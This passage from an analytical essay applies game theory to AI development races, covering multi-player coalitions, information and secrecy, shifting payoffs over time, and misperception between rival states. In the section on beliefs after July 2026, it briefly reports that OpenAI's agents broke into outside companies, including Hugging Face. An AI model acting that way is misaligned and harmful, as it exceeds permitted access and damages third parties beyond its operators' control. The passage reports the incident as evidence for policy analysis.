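### Coalitions that leave some players out

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a general way to work out whether restraint works only if everyone takes part. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with ice hockey players who don't wear helmets because the others don't, although most would welcome a rule that made everyone wear one. Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma to any number of people, each of whom is better off the more of the others cooperate. He defines k as the smallest number of cooperators who are better off than if everybody defected, even though the rest still defect.

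If k equals n, only an agreement that includes everyone is worth signing. If k is less than n, a smaller group can gain on its own, although the players who stay out gain more. Schelling's examples show how much k depends on the problem. If enough whalers hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back can't benefit from doing so, however many they are. A lighthouse needs only enough shipowners to share its cost, however many others use the light for free.

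In RAND's model k equals n, because one accelerator brings on the whole cost. A danger that grows with the number of rushed projects gives a different answer. Suppose that there are ten developers and that each one that accelerates adds 0.1 to a cost that all ten bear:

| Developers holding back | Payoff to each cautious developer | Payoff to each accelerating developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.8 |
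| 4 | 1.76 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 2.04 | 2.93 |
| 10 | 2.8 | – |

Here k is 5. If five developers hold back, they get 1.9 each, slightly more than the 1.8 they would get if all ten raced, while the five who race get 2.7. Each of the cautious five could do better by racing too, so they would need a contract or a law to keep them all holding back.

Schelling also noticed that a coalition can be too large for the remaining players to want to join. When five hold back, the other five would gain by joining as a group, because full restraint gives them 2.8 instead of 2.7. When six hold back, the remaining four have no reason to join, because they already get 2.93. The six could still threaten to disband, but the threat would work only if the four believed it.

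The same numbers can also represent two countries. Suppose the ten developers belong to two blocs of five, and each bloc decides for all its members. If the other bloc holds back, a bloc gets 2.8 per member by holding back and 2.7 by racing. If the other bloc races, it gets 1.9 by holding back and 1.8 by racing. Holding back is dominant for both blocs because each takes account of the harm its members do to one another, whereas a developer deciding alone would rather race. If the added cost is halved to 0.05, the two blocs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling found that two equal blocs can also end up in a stag hunt or something like chicken, so grouping players into two sides doesn't tell an analyst which two-player game results.

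### Does rivalry fade in a crowd?

The payoffs so far assume that each player cares only about its own result. Realist scholars of international relations argue that states also care about relative gains, meaning whether a deal benefits a rival more than it benefits them. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that this concern impedes cooperation between two states, but showed that it matters less with more than two competitors.

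A state that cares about relative gains may refuse a deal in a two-player game but accept it when there are more players. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to one state and 4 to its partner, and each state's score is its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. With only these two states, the first scores 3 − 4 = −1 and refuses. If there are also three states that get nothing from the deal, the others' average gain falls to 1. The first state then scores 3 − 1 = 2 and accepts, because it gains more than those three states even though it gains less than its partner.

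The result was controversial. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument rather than answer it. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, pointed out that the number of states usually grows because an existing state breaks up, and argued that states compare percentage gains. Under those assumptions, concern about relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions.

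For AI, the result depends on which states a government compares itself with. If Washington measures its position only against Beijing, other states make no difference. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are most central, which fairly describes frontier AI.

### A race between many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known many-player model of an AI race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

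A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But its own safety level matters only if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time, so the extra danger costs it ε/n. The two effects balance at

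s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1:

| What teams know | μ = 3, two teams | μ = 3, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
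|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 15% | 50% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When teams know everyone's capability, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a larger field usually has a closer runner-up.

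Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams. With the forum essay's values (winning 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9), e is only 0.2, which lowers the risks for five teams at μ = 3 from 40%, 50% and 54% to 0%, 1% and 15%. A team that considers disaster much worse than defeat therefore has a low e, however much it dislikes its rivals.

The model's main weakness for this purpose is that every team draws its capability from the same range. A tenth developer that is years behind would add much less danger than the formulas imply. In simulated races between language-model agents, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that unsafe choices didn't rise steadily with group size.

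### Should rivals know where they stand?

In every column of the table, the disaster risk is lowest or joint lowest when teams know nothing. This result is awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to be more transparent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that part of it depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. The paper models a race between two states in which luck plays a role. The chance of winning depends on the gap between the states' scores, multiplied by a number m called decisiveness. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%.

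When capabilities are public in their model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In their simulation with strong enmity (0.9) and μ = 1.44, these safety cuts make public information riskier than private information only when m is above 6. Below that, public information is safer. Knowing nothing remains at least as safe as private information, but a government usually has some idea of what its own laboratories can do.

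Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up, and in 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. The example is suggestive, but they chose only one historical race for each combination of secrecy and capability gap, so their cases show that the mechanism is possible without testing it.

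Both models are static, so a team can't use what it learns to respond to a rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a company can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can stop developing but can't restart. At some level of technology, a firm would want to stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. If firms immediately see when another stops and know each other to be rational, none goes past that level. A footnote extends the argument to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and stop too, down to the last, which has no reason to continue alone.

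So ten developers don't necessarily face the 63% problem, provided they can watch one another closely. But when detection is delayed, each firm would rather stop second. In the two-firm version, both may race forever if the delay is long enough, or if each doubts that the other would ever stop. Adding firms makes it more likely that at least one of them causes such doubts.

### Middle powers, chip suppliers and open models

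A US–China matrix also leaves out states and companies that aren't in the race but can change it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some control over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate.

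A middle power with no frontier AI developer can't slow the race by restraining its own firms. It can bar models that fail a safety standard from its market, which works like a fine on racing. But each middle power would prefer that the others bar these models while its own firms keep using the best ones, so middle powers face a many-person dilemma of their own. Schelling's k would then be the smallest number of markets whose combined loss would cost a developer more than it gains by rushing.

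Middle powers might also help great powers trust each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, technologically capable "swing states" can mediate between them and certify what each is doing. In the stag hunt with c = 3, a broker that raised each side's confidence in the other's restraint from 60% to 70% would make restraint worthwhile. Both sides would have to accept the broker as neutral, which is a problem for American allies.

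The suppliers of AI hardware have more direct power. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept the machines out of China since 2019. In RAND's terms, this changes x, the chance that a country can still win when its rival accelerates. A supplier willing to cut off both sides could in principle punish whichever one broke an agreement, but Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so this leverage works mainly against China.

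Developers that publish their models' weights create a different problem, because anyone can then build on their work. Suppose the United States and China both hold back, but with probability z someone else brings on the cost c anyway. Mutual restraint then reduces the expected cost by only (1 − z)c. With c = 3 and a gain of 2 from speeding up, the game stays a stag hunt only while z is below one third. If z is 40%, speeding up against a cautious rival yields a net gain of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma because of what a third party might do. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that races become more dangerous when the eventual loser's carelessness also matters.

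### When two players are enough

Schelling's paper contains a useful test. If two coalitions can take for granted what everyone outside them will do, the analyst can leave the outsiders out as players and treat their behaviour as a fixed feature of the game, like c. The Dutch ban on selling the machines to China passes this test as long as it stays in place whatever Washington and Beijing do. If the Dutch might lift the ban in response to a US–China agreement, the Netherlands is a player.

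Roussel and colleagues defend their two-state model by arguing that the computing infrastructure and talent needed for superintelligence are extremely concentrated. That is reasonable for now, and they expect that having more players would leave less room for a moratorium. But each country's developers don't necessarily act as a bloc just because resources are concentrated, and in 2026 the American companies often didn't.

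*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines the two views. Its draft treaty gives the United States and China the first seats on a governing council and adds other states with leverage over AI as necessary, because a small council can respond faster. But the treaty also aims to stop everyone else from advancing AI towards superintelligence, so even if two states negotiate the deal, enforcing it involves everyone with enough chips.

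How long a two-player model stays reasonable depends on how quickly outsiders catch up. If z were 5% today and grew by five percentage points a year, the two countries would be in a stag hunt for five years and in a prisoner's dilemma from the sixth, even if neither country's preferences changed.

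## What changes when payoffs shift as the technology advances?

In the last example, the game between two countries changed from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma when outsiders caught up. The players' own choices can also change the game. A year of racing may bring AGI closer, give one player a lead, or put models into use before anyone knows how to make them safe.

### The same matrix again, or a new one

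In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff matrix every round, and only their memory of how the other behaved carries over. In a stochastic game, the matrix depends on a state, such as how much each side knows, and the state changes through the players' actions or by chance.

Even patient players can sustain restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only if neither knows which round will be the last. If both know, they will race in the last round, because nobody can punish them afterwards. In the round before, restraint can't secure cooperation in the last round, so they race there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

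AGI also ends the game when it arrives, so RAND's 2025 study includes a second model, played in rounds. In each round, the two countries choose between Baseline and Accelerated, and AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it arrives, they get the payoffs from the one-shot matrix. If it doesn't, they get interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both choose Baseline, D each if both choose Accelerated, and, if only one accelerates, F for that country and E for its rival.

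Suppose first that each country picks one strategy and sticks to it until AGI arrives. Mutual caution is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The left side contains the familiar net gain from racing alone, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the running example with c = 1. The right side is what a country earns per round by being cautious, minus what it would earn by racing alone. RAND doesn't estimate it, so let it be 0.5. On average p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI, and the interim gain builds up over all of them:

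| p | Average rounds without AGI | Total interim gain from caution | Gain from racing alone | Is mutual caution stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | yes |
| 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 1 | borderline |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | no |

RAND concludes that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but this depends on C being larger than F. C could easily be smaller, since a country with better models may sell more of them long before AGI. If C − F = −0.5, caution is never stable with c = 1. With c = 3, which makes the one-shot game a stag hunt, caution is worth 1 more than racing when AGI arrives but 0.5 less in every earlier round, so it is stable only if the chance of arrival is above one third per round. A distant AGI makes cooperation harder in this case, because the country that races collects the interim profits for longer.

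### Why a near end weakens the threat of punishment

In that version, neither country reacts to the other. RAND also considers a "grim trigger", where both countries are cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

The effect is easiest to see with no interim returns and c = 1. If both stay cautious, each expects 6. A cheat gets 7 if AGI arrives in the round in which it cheats. Otherwise the cheat ends up in a mutual race worth 5. If h is the chance of arrival per round (that is, 1 − p), cheating is worth

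7h + 5(1 − h) = 5 + 2h,

which is below 6 only if h is below 50%. At 10% the cheat expects 5.2, and at 60% it expects 6.2. The punishment is the same in both cases, but at 60% the cheat will probably never face it. Sytsma and Moon's later RAND model, with secret cheating, has the same weakness.

RAND keeps the yearly chance of arrival fixed and lists this as a limitation. Restraint is much harder to sustain if the chance rises. Suppose it is 10% in the first year and goes up by ten points a year, and both governments know this. In year six it reaches 60% and restraint fails. With no future restraint to lose, both countries also race in year five, and the same reasoning applies back to the first year. They therefore race from the start, although a fixed 10% would have let them hold back indefinitely. Real governments can't forecast nearly this well, which leaves some room for restraint. In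 a stag hunt, restraint doesn't unravel this way, because a country with a cautious rival prefers caution even in the final round.

### A round that looks like deadlock

A matrix can also misclassify a game because it covers too short a period. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides a clean example, quite apart from how its participants behaved. In each round, two players choose safe or unsafe development:

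| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2* |

This is a deadlock, so an analyst who saw only this matrix would conclude that neither player wanted an agreement.

But the round is part of a race. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, safe development moves a player forward 1 step and unsafe development moves them 1.5 steps. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and the players get 50 each if they tie. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk m.

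Two players who are always safe expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. Two who are always unsafe expect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, 1 − m. Mutual safety is therefore better once m is above about 13%. A lone unsafe player expects 121.6 × (1 − m), and its safe rival gets 5.4. For the whole race, the payoffs are:

| Maximum risk m | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
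| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | deadlock |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | stag hunt |
| 95% | 6.1 | 59 | 3.4 | 5.4 | safety is dominant |

The matrix for a single round is identical in all four rows.

Even these totals are misleading because they assume that each player is always safe or always unsafe. If m is 60%, a player could instead be unsafe once and then copy the rival's previous move. Against a rival who is always safe, this player finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race, the risk of a setback is under 7% and the expected payoff is about 103, far better than 59. Always being safe is therefore not an equilibrium strategy at 60%, even though the table shows a stag hunt. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four strategies studied is to start safe and then copy the rival's previous move. A player who does this against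 an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, never wins and so never risks a setback.

That last result wouldn't carry over to an AI catastrophe. In this game the setback hurts only the player who took the risk, but a country that holds back in AI development is still exposed to its rival's accident.

### Deploy now or wait until it's safer

States can also wait for knowledge to improve. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, begins with the Manhattan Project, where in 1942 Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945, which they carried out partly because they feared a German bomb.

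In their model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and move up by chance. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state at level 2 can deploy the level 1 version more safely than a state that has only just reached level 1. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. Both states receive −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner receives 0 and the loser receives −e, where e is the enmity between the states and is less than 1.

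The two states therefore face a different matrix at each combination of knowledge levels, and two of the results are surprising.

Safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a risk of more than about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait. If the laggard then catches up before either reaches level 3, both deploy the weaker version, whose risk is 5%. If the risk of the powerful version is below about 17%, both states always deploy it immediately. Applying the model's formulas shows that cutting that risk from 25% to 15% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 16%. Further safety improvements then reduce the chance of disaster, since the states are already deploying the most powerful version.

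This comparison uses the safest equilibrium in each case, and real rivals may not reach it. Stafford and colleagues also think the effect is less likely between bitter enemies, who may be deploying the dangerous version anyway.

The second result, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is that a laggard with little chance of winning, or only moderate enmity towards the leader, waits until it has caught up before deploying. A capable laggard that badly wants to avoid losing deploys its best version immediately, despite the risk. Catching up would reduce the danger, because it could then deploy something equally effective at less risk. In the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Those states choose their level of safety only once, whereas states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait until they understand the technology better.

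For American policy, this suggests that a modest lead over a hostile and capable China could be more dangerous than either a tie or an overwhelming lead. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as advice to widen or close gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never lowers the risk. Their main results also hold with three players and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But the model has just three levels of knowledge and a fixed rate of progress, so a state can't speed up its research.

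### Capability and safety on separate clocks

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can each advance at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. The paper allows the rate of disaster, called the hazard, to grow with this gap, but here it is a constant λ for simplicity. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing at speed g, exactly as fast as safety does.

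Suppose the two firms are level and at the limit of what is safe. If both race instead of pacing, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth and takes on the hazard λ. Both prefer to race if λ is below that gain, as in a deadlock, and to pace together if λ is above it.

A firm whose rival races regardless gives up more by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground to the rival. If λ is below this second amount, racing is still an equilibrium, so the firms may end up either racing or slowing down, as in a stag hunt. If λ is above it, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down even if its rival won't.

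With α = 2 and β = 1, values the paper also uses, and a hazard of 0.4, everything depends on how fast safety research moves:

| Speed of safety research (g) | Hazard above which pacing can hold | Hazard above which racing can't last | Result at a hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | racing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pacing |

Faster safety research favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but can encourage recklessness in the Stafford model, because the two models involve different kinds of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the research lets a careful firm keep growing, so the firm gives up less by holding back. In the Stafford model, it makes the most dangerous version of the technology slightly less dangerous, so a firm risks less by deploying it.

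How far the race has already gone also matters. In this model, AI systems already in use stay dangerous during a pause, so pausing does not reduce the danger until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.8, g = 0.5 and the paper's discount rate of 3, two level firms will pause if safety needs no more than about 0.1 units of time to catch up. If it needs longer, they race and never stop. Two firms can therefore lose the chance of a stable agreement by waiting too long, even if their preferences stay the same.

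The model so far has no prisoner's dilemma, because a firm's rival responds at once if it breaks away, leaving it no time to gain the temptation payoff. Secrecy brings the dilemma back, and pacing then survives only if firms can hide new capabilities for no more than a short time before deployment. With the same numbers, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but if one unit were a year, 0.35 would be about four months. If the delay is longer, both firms would still prefer that both pace, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay.

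The model leaves out governments, and its firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

### Beliefs about the payoffs after July 2026

Governments and companies act on the payoffs they believe in, and an accident can quickly change those beliefs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Such agents were presumably just as dangerous the day before, but anyone who had set c at 1 now had a reason to raise it, perhaps by enough to turn RAND's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

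People do appear to have revised their estimates. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition kept gaining signatures, reaching 1,386 by mid-September according to Fudenberg and Koh. Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February but called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, and OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for a rival. *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, cites the Hugging Face hack and argues that companies seriously understate the risk when they resist regulation for the sake of American competitiveness, since governments can correct an overly strict rule but perhaps not a catastrophe.

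This evidence is fairly weak. OpenAI may have paused because misbehaving agents endangered the company itself, which is closer to the private setback in the laboratory game than to RAND's shared cost. Both companies may also have had commercial reasons to support new rules. President Trump refused a slowdown, which suggests that the estimate behind American policy hardly changed, at least in public.

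Continued racing doesn't show that countries' beliefs about the payoffs stayed the same, because a country in a stag hunt also races if it doesn't trust its rival.

The break-in may also have raised estimates of the prize. Gan splits the incentive to race into impatience, the danger a racer imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. Agents that can break into companies are evidence of danger, but also of what the winner of the contest would own. Suppose the July break-in led a government to raise c from 1 to 3 and the value of first place over second from 8 to 14. The gain from accelerating would rise from 2 to 3.5, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the break-in was a reason to slow down or to hurry.

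Anyone who publishes a matrix for AI rivalry should therefore date it and state its assumptions about the danger, the prize, the leader's margin and the time left before AGI. The break-in did not invalidate RAND's formulas, but numbers put into them in June 2026 may have been wrong by August. The chance of AGI arriving in a given round could go out of date even without an accident. With c = 1 and a grim trigger, raising that chance from 40% to 60% lifts the value of cheating from 5.8 to 6.2. Mutual restraint, worth 6, then stops being stable, even though neither government has changed its mind about the danger or the prize.

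## What happens when rivals misread each other?

A government can correctly judge the danger, the potential gains and its own preferences and still choose badly if it misjudges what its rival wants. Hypergames model such mistakes formally by giving each player its own view of the game. The political scientist Robert Jervis focused instead on which mistakes governments tend to make, and described two that call for opposite policies.

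### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted a spiral model of rivalry with a deterrence model. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout for a course on American foreign policy, sets out the two side by side.

In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens another, hoping it will behave better. The other state becomes frightened or offended and acts more aggressively. The first then decides that its punishment was too mild and increases it. This can bring two states close to war even when they disagree about very little, so conciliation is the better policy under this model.

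In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions, hoping its rival will behave better. The rival thinks its threats won the concessions, so it makes more threats and larger demands. When the first state stands firm, the rival assumes it is bluffing and may go too far. The model therefore implies that the first state should stand firm from the beginning.

According to the notes on adambrown.info, Jervis later linked the spiral to the years before the First World War, when states exaggerated one another's hostility, and deterrence to the years before the Second, when the aggressors underestimated how willing other powers were to fight.

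The advice conflicts because the two kinds of rival respond in opposite ways to the chance that country A will race. A rival with the stag hunt payoffs T = 5, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 1 races if it thinks that chance is above one third. A rival with the chicken payoffs T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1 races if it thinks the chance is below one half, because it expects A to give way.

| Rival's estimate of the chance that A races | Stag-hunt rival | Chicken rival |
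|---|---|---|
| 20% | holds back | races |
| 40% | races | races |
| 60% | races | holds back |

A threat makes A look more likely to race, which leads a rival playing chicken to hold back and a rival in a stag hunt to race. A concession has the opposite effect on each. If the rival sees a 40% chance that A will race, it races in either game, so an ambiguous policy can be worse than a clearly firm or clearly restrained one.

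Some spirals begin without a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict process that feeds itself, and criticises Jervis for never spelling out its elements. One of his three types comes from the security dilemma, in which the steps that make one state safer make another less safe. The first state knows that its precautions threaten others and takes them anyway, so better information alone wouldn't stop the spiral.

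### What would tell the two models apart

The MIT handout suggests asking four things about the rival:

- Does it want more than it now demands, and does it know this about itself? A conscious aggressor reads a concession as weakness. With an aggressor that sees itself as a victim, as the Kaiser's Germany did, conciliation may be safer.
- Are its demands legitimate, and does it think they are? Giving in to an illegitimate demand sets a wider precedent.
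- How strong is it? A strong state is more likely to think that its threats produced the concession.
- Would the thing it demands help it to take more later?

A rival's reactions reveal more about whether it is frightened or ambitious than its weapons do, because both kinds of state arm. A rival that arms faster after threats and slows down after concessions fits the spiral model, and one that does the opposite fits the deterrence model. But governments rarely try both threats and concessions in similar conditions, and an ambitious rival can behave well for a while after a concession.

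Private records are better evidence, though they usually come too late. Evangelista's *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* examines talks in which Washington and Moscow had nearly agreed on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955, but which then failed. Declassified American documents indicate that the United States didn't want an agreement at the time, so the game wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, and building trust would not have produced a treaty. Someone who knew only that the talks failed might blame mistrust.

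### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as stronger or more hostile than the evidence supports. The two standard examples come from the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force is thought to have flown the same bombers past the stand twice, and American analysts inferred that the Soviets were mass-producing them. The second example is Khrushchev's boasts about missiles two years later.

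| | American estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers | up to 800 by about 1960 | fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 10 to 25 launchers in the US estimate of September 1961, and probably only 4 in fact |

The missile figures, from a 1958 intelligence estimate, described what Soviet industry could build, but people in political debates cited them as what it was building. According to a New York Review of Books article on the opponents of arms control, pessimistic officials habitually treated worst cases as probable in this way, and the Soviet threat seldom exceeded the worst case. The article also cites a false alarm about Soviet missile defences, which distorted American strategy until the early 1970s.

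The supposed missile gap benefited people on both sides. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Khrushchev got the prestige of a missile force without paying for one. By the autumn of 1961 Washington knew that it was ahead, but it went on to deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

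A threat can be real even if somebody profits from it. Lecture notes on misperception from MIT OpenCourseWare describe armed forces and their suppliers as one source of false beliefs, because organisations want size, wealth and autonomy. The main examples are Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. But the notes also give Germany since 1945 and the United States since 1985 as counter-examples, and acknowledge that the theory doesn't fit many militaries.

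*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI. Technology companies benefit from talk of an arms race because it helps keep regulation light, but this doesn't explain why officials who sincerely want security also believe in the race. The paper suggests that they like the idea because it offers a clear enemy, decisive action and the prospect of winning.

### How two cautious countries end up in an arms race

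Suppose that countries A and B both have the stag-hunt payoffs from above. The game they are actually in is:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6* | 1, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 1 | 3, 3* |

But A believes that B would rather have the upper hand, and puts B's payoff for arming alone at 7 instead of 5. A therefore sees this game:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
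| A arms | 5, 1 | 3, 3* |

A wrongly believes that B will arm whatever A does, because B would get 7 instead of 6 if A doesn't arm, and 3 instead of 1 if A does. A's best reply is to arm, which gives A 3 instead of 1. B makes the same mistake about A and also arms, so each gets 3 when both could have had 6.

Neither of the two countries would arm if it were sure that the other wouldn't. But an observer who sees both arming, and hears each warn that the other would exploit any restraint, could easily mistake the situation for a prisoner's dilemma. The mistake matters because restraint in a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or repeated play, whereas these two countries need only good evidence about each other.

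Rivals who misread each other are unlikely to correct the mistake by watching what the other does. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B wants the upper hand, in which case B would certainly arm. A also thinks that a cautious B would arm only 20% of the time, because A assumes everyone can see that it is peaceful. When B arms, A's estimate that B wants the upper hand rises to 83%, and when B arms again, it rises to 96%. If A understood that a cautious B might be afraid of it and would arm 90% of the time, the same two observations would raise the estimate only to 53% and then to 55%.

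The only difference is what A assumes about how others see it. This closely matches the MIT handout's psychological explanation of spirals, in which policymakers underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, think that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. They then mistake the hostility they have provoked for unprovoked malice.

A little experimental evidence suggests that fear alone can produce aggression. In *War or Peace?*, a study of Chinese, Japanese and American university students, participants struck pre-emptively more because they expected an attack than because they wanted to attack. The American students didn't show the predicted bias against the other groups, and students may not behave like generals.

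### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

The psychologist Scott Plous thought the nuclear arms race had roughly this structure, and called it a perceptual dilemma. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) used survey data from the US Senate and from "surrogate" Soviet political elites, who stood in for Soviet leaders, along with political declarations from both countries. He examined how each side valued the outcomes in the matrix (both arm, both disarm, or one arms alone) and how it thought the other side valued them. The two sides saw the matrix differently, and in his view neither saw the true value of the outcomes.

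Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gave three conditions for a perceptual dilemma:

- Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome.
- Both want above all to avoid disarming while the other side arms.
- Each believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

For this paper he asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders preferred. He acknowledged that both superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, and that the perceptual dilemma described the rivalry better only in its last years.

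The evidence has weaknesses. Senators answering a survey have a reason to say that mutual disarmament is their first preference, and public declarations are partly propaganda. Evangelista's documents show, for example, that the American government negotiated over disarmament in 1955 without wanting a deal. Stand-ins for Soviet leaders may also have misjudged those leaders' preferences. In a separate survey about the superpowers, Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace campaigners more often saw a prisoner's dilemma. That doesn't refute Plous, though, because a perceptual dilemma would look like a prisoner's dilemma to outsiders.

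His remedy was a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. Plous (1987) had already tested something similar in an experiment, comparing a strategy that matched the other player's moves with one that began with unconditional cooperation before matching.

A player risks little by cooperating first if it does so for a limited time. Suppose that A and B are both arming, with payoffs of 3 each per round, and that ten rounds remain. If A keeps arming, it gets 30 in total. A could instead hold back for one round, for a payoff of 1. If B was arming only out of fear and now holds back as well, A gets 6 in each of the other nine rounds, or 55 in total. If B carries on arming, A goes back to arming and ends with 28. Holding back is worth trying if the chance that B will do the same is above about 7%.

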